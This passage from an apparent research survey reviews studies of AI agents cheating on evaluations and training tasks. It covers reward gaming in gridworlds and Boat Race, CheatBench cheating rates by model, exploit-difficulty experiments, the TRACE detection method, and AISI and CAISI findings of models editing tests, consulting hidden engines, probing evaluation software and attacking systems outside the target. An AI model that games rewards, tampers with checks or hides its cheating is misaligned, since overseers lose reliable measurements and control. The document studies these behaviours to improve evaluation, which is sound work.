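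GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward and 3.4 of hidden reward, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 7.8 and 3.8. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both. Visits to the bucket would produce the gaps seen in the first three models. But the highest possible observed reward is about 55, so none of the models came close to exploiting the bucket fully. The prompts also left out the goal, the reward structure and what the tiles do, to stop models from recognizing the old experiments. Without that information, an agent could easily have stepped onto the bucket by accident. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score for not avoiding an off-switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for something to collect.

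Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds. They left out Tomato Watering, so the training doesn't test tampering, but it does show how an optimizer can learn a shortcut. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward settled at about 22 and their hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the task, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24.

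So the shortcut earned no more reward than whole laps. The trained models settled on it because they found it immediately and never tried a whole lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. This matches the earlier case of an agent that stops at the first route that is good enough. A method that gave credit for individual steps did not help in the two other gridworlds where the researchers tried it. In one of these, a prompt that told the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Before training, these smaller models had shown no such gap between observed and hidden reward, because they did badly on both.

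### Harder work and harder exploits

The cost model predicts that agents will cheat more when honest work gets harder, and less when the exploit gets harder. Roth and colleagues tested both predictions. To test the first, they made three games harder by cutting the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two, raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Cheating increased with difficulty for most of the five models and games.

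The second half of the experiment kept Wordle the same and varied only how hard it was to find a file containing the answer. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among decoys, with the key in a different folder. Hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when they were told where it was and never when they had to look for it. Because every level had one planted exploit, this is the cleanest evidence that the effort an exploit takes matters separately from the number of exploits. The easiest level is a little suspect, because telling an agent where a file is may sound like permission to read it.

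Much of the effort of using an exploit goes into finding it, which an agent may only have to do once. Roth and colleagues had agents play a series of ten games and let them remember the previous ones. Agents often needed several games to discover the answer file, but those that had used it once almost always used it again. An exploit that seems to take too much effort for a single task may therefore be worth finding when there are a hundred.

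Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, detect cheating by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The researchers cut this off at various points, make the model answer at once, and record how often the answer would earn the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that can already give the rewarded answer after 10 percent of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that needs 90 percent scores about 0.1. If a model scores higher after training than before on problems that should need real work, it has probably found a shortcut.

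The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to cheat. In one version of the mathematics task, the problem number encoded the correct answer. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to use these loopholes while writing plausible working, sometimes with a minus sign added at the end. In one test with leaked answers, the method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was close to the maximum of 1, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming tasks, the method scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. The method works only if cheating is easier than doing the task, so these results suggest that the loopholes were easier. But they were all task-side shortcuts, and the researchers had designed them to be easy.

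A further experiment varied the effort needed to use the leaked answer. The prompt might contain 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, and harder versions needed two or three steps of arithmetic. The extra steps slowed down training, but in every version the model ended up with nearly the maximum reward. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models cheat when cheating is easier than the task. The result supports only half of that idea, since even three steps of arithmetic are presumably easier than the problem itself. A full test would include a hint that takes more work than an honest solution, to see whether the model then stops cheating.

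An agent that meets a well-hidden exploit for the first time may give up and play honestly. But training repeats the search thousands of times, so making the exploit moderately harder to find may only delay its discovery. Hiding an answer file a little better is therefore likely to work better in an evaluation than in training.

Some tasks in CheatBench have no honest route to success, although the agent doesn't know this. The protein checker accepts only the colleague's sequences. The checker for a jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts a planted number unrelated to the picture. The creative writing checker grants a tie only to a near copy of the reference story. The nine agents cheated in an average of 68 percent of runs in protein design, compared with 22 percent in software engineering, where they repair ordinary faults. The categories differ in too many other ways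 for this comparison to isolate the effect of impossibility, but the overall CheatBench rates come from agents whose honest attempts often keep failing.

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, produced a more extreme case. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

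The agent's idea of the task matters as well as the task's difficulty. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation by Dean Valentine in which an agent plays against the chess program Stockfish and can secretly consult an engine. The original prompt asks the agent to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do unaided. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. The researchers then changed one sentence to say that they wanted to measure chess ability "with other players". The rates fell to 15 percent and zero, over 20 games for each model and prompt. Honest play against Stockfish was still hopeless and the engine was just as easy to reach, but the agent's idea of the task had changed. An impossible request may lead the agent to think that the user expects it to use every tool it can find.

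### Different models on the same tasks

Phan and colleagues offered all nine agents the same kinds of opportunity to cheat, but overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Treated as probabilities, those rates make the odds of cheating about 28 times as high for Grok 4.7 as for Claude Opus 5.5. The number of available routes cannot explain this difference because it was the same for both agents, so the weights in the earlier formula have to account for all of it.

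A weaker model might cheat less because it cannot find the opportunities, and CheatBench provides some evidence of this. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did. Better search therefore gives an agent more routes it can use, as the argument from scale predicts. The two older agents also acted less often on the clues they did find, so willingness changed too.

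CheatBench also shows that models do not fall into a single order from honest to dishonest. The table gives the percentage of cheating in four of the benchmark's ten categories and the overall average.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Protein design | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
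| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 35 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 34 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 90 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 95 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 15 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never used the engine in board games but looked for the existing fix in 68 percent of the software tasks. Grok 4.7 did almost the reverse, so ranking the two models by one category would give the wrong order for the other. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely cheated in other categories, but it opened someone else's supposed proof in most of the mathematics tasks.

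The same model can also behave very differently when the available exploits stay the same. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut the average rate for GPT-6 Astra from 47 to 3 percent, and for Claude Fable 5.1 from 46 to 13. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 75 to 59, and a gentler reminder to do its own work was followed by a slightly higher rate. The software that connects a model to its tools matters as well. Excluding sycophancy, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42 percent with Meta's own agent software and 97 percent with a general-purpose alternative. A forecast based on counting routes would have to be the same for both.

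Much of this variation probably comes from training. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and concludes that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, strongly influence it. In EvilGenie's wider comparison, hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models but not across all developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked sound problems far more often than any other model. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models can solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly, so the decline might mean only that hacking has moved to harder tasks.

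These comparisons rule out the number of exploits as a sufficient explanation, but they do not show that the number has no effect. Showing that would require an experiment in which the same model does the same honest work with one, ten and a hundred exploits of equal difficulty, and none of these studies ran one. Roth and colleagues come closest, since their design can add exploits to a game one at a time, but they varied the exploit's difficulty rather than the number of exploits.

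### Cheating that nobody planted

Planted clues make cheating easier to measure but probably also more common, since an agent in ordinary work seldom finds a log file that points directly to the answer. CAISI instead searched the records of evaluations it had run for other purposes. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Out of 498 software tasks, o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests or removing checks, and o3 passed two by looking up newer versions of the code. On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, which some models attempted several times, GPT-5 found a published solution online in three cases and o3 in one. In a test that required crashing a server by exploiting a particular security flaw, GPT-4o instead sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

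All of these successes were on the task side, partly because the evaluators' scoring system restored the original tests before grading, so editing them had no effect. All five models edited the tests at least once on the software tasks, and o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. Counting only successful cheating misses this tampering, which o4-mini attempted more often than it successfully fitted its code to the tests. CAISI had no matching runs with unprotected tests, so it's unclear from its records whether the protection pushed models towards other shortcuts.

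AISI's cybersecurity evaluations did not plant opportunities or ask models to cheat either. The models had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, under rules that limited what they could attack. All five models analysed sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. The last method uses the measuring channel to get information, not to falsify a result. Models often tried several methods, sometimes in one run, so a single label per run would omit some of what they did. Such behaviour has also had consequences outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards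 broke into research infrastructure and then into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and investigators identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

The true rates may be higher than the reported ones. AISI used a language model to search the transcripts and treats its figures as lower bounds. Asking the models was not a good substitute, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. *RewardHackingAgents* relies on a file log for its finding of no leakage, but the log can miss data that an agent reads through a separate process. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on CheatBench means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

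Hidden tests miss cases too. Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, expecting programs with hard-coded answers to fail them. The hidden tests caught the few such programs that passed all the visible tests on sound problems. But in three runs, Claude Code submitted a rough method that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same set as the visible ones and had the same gaps.
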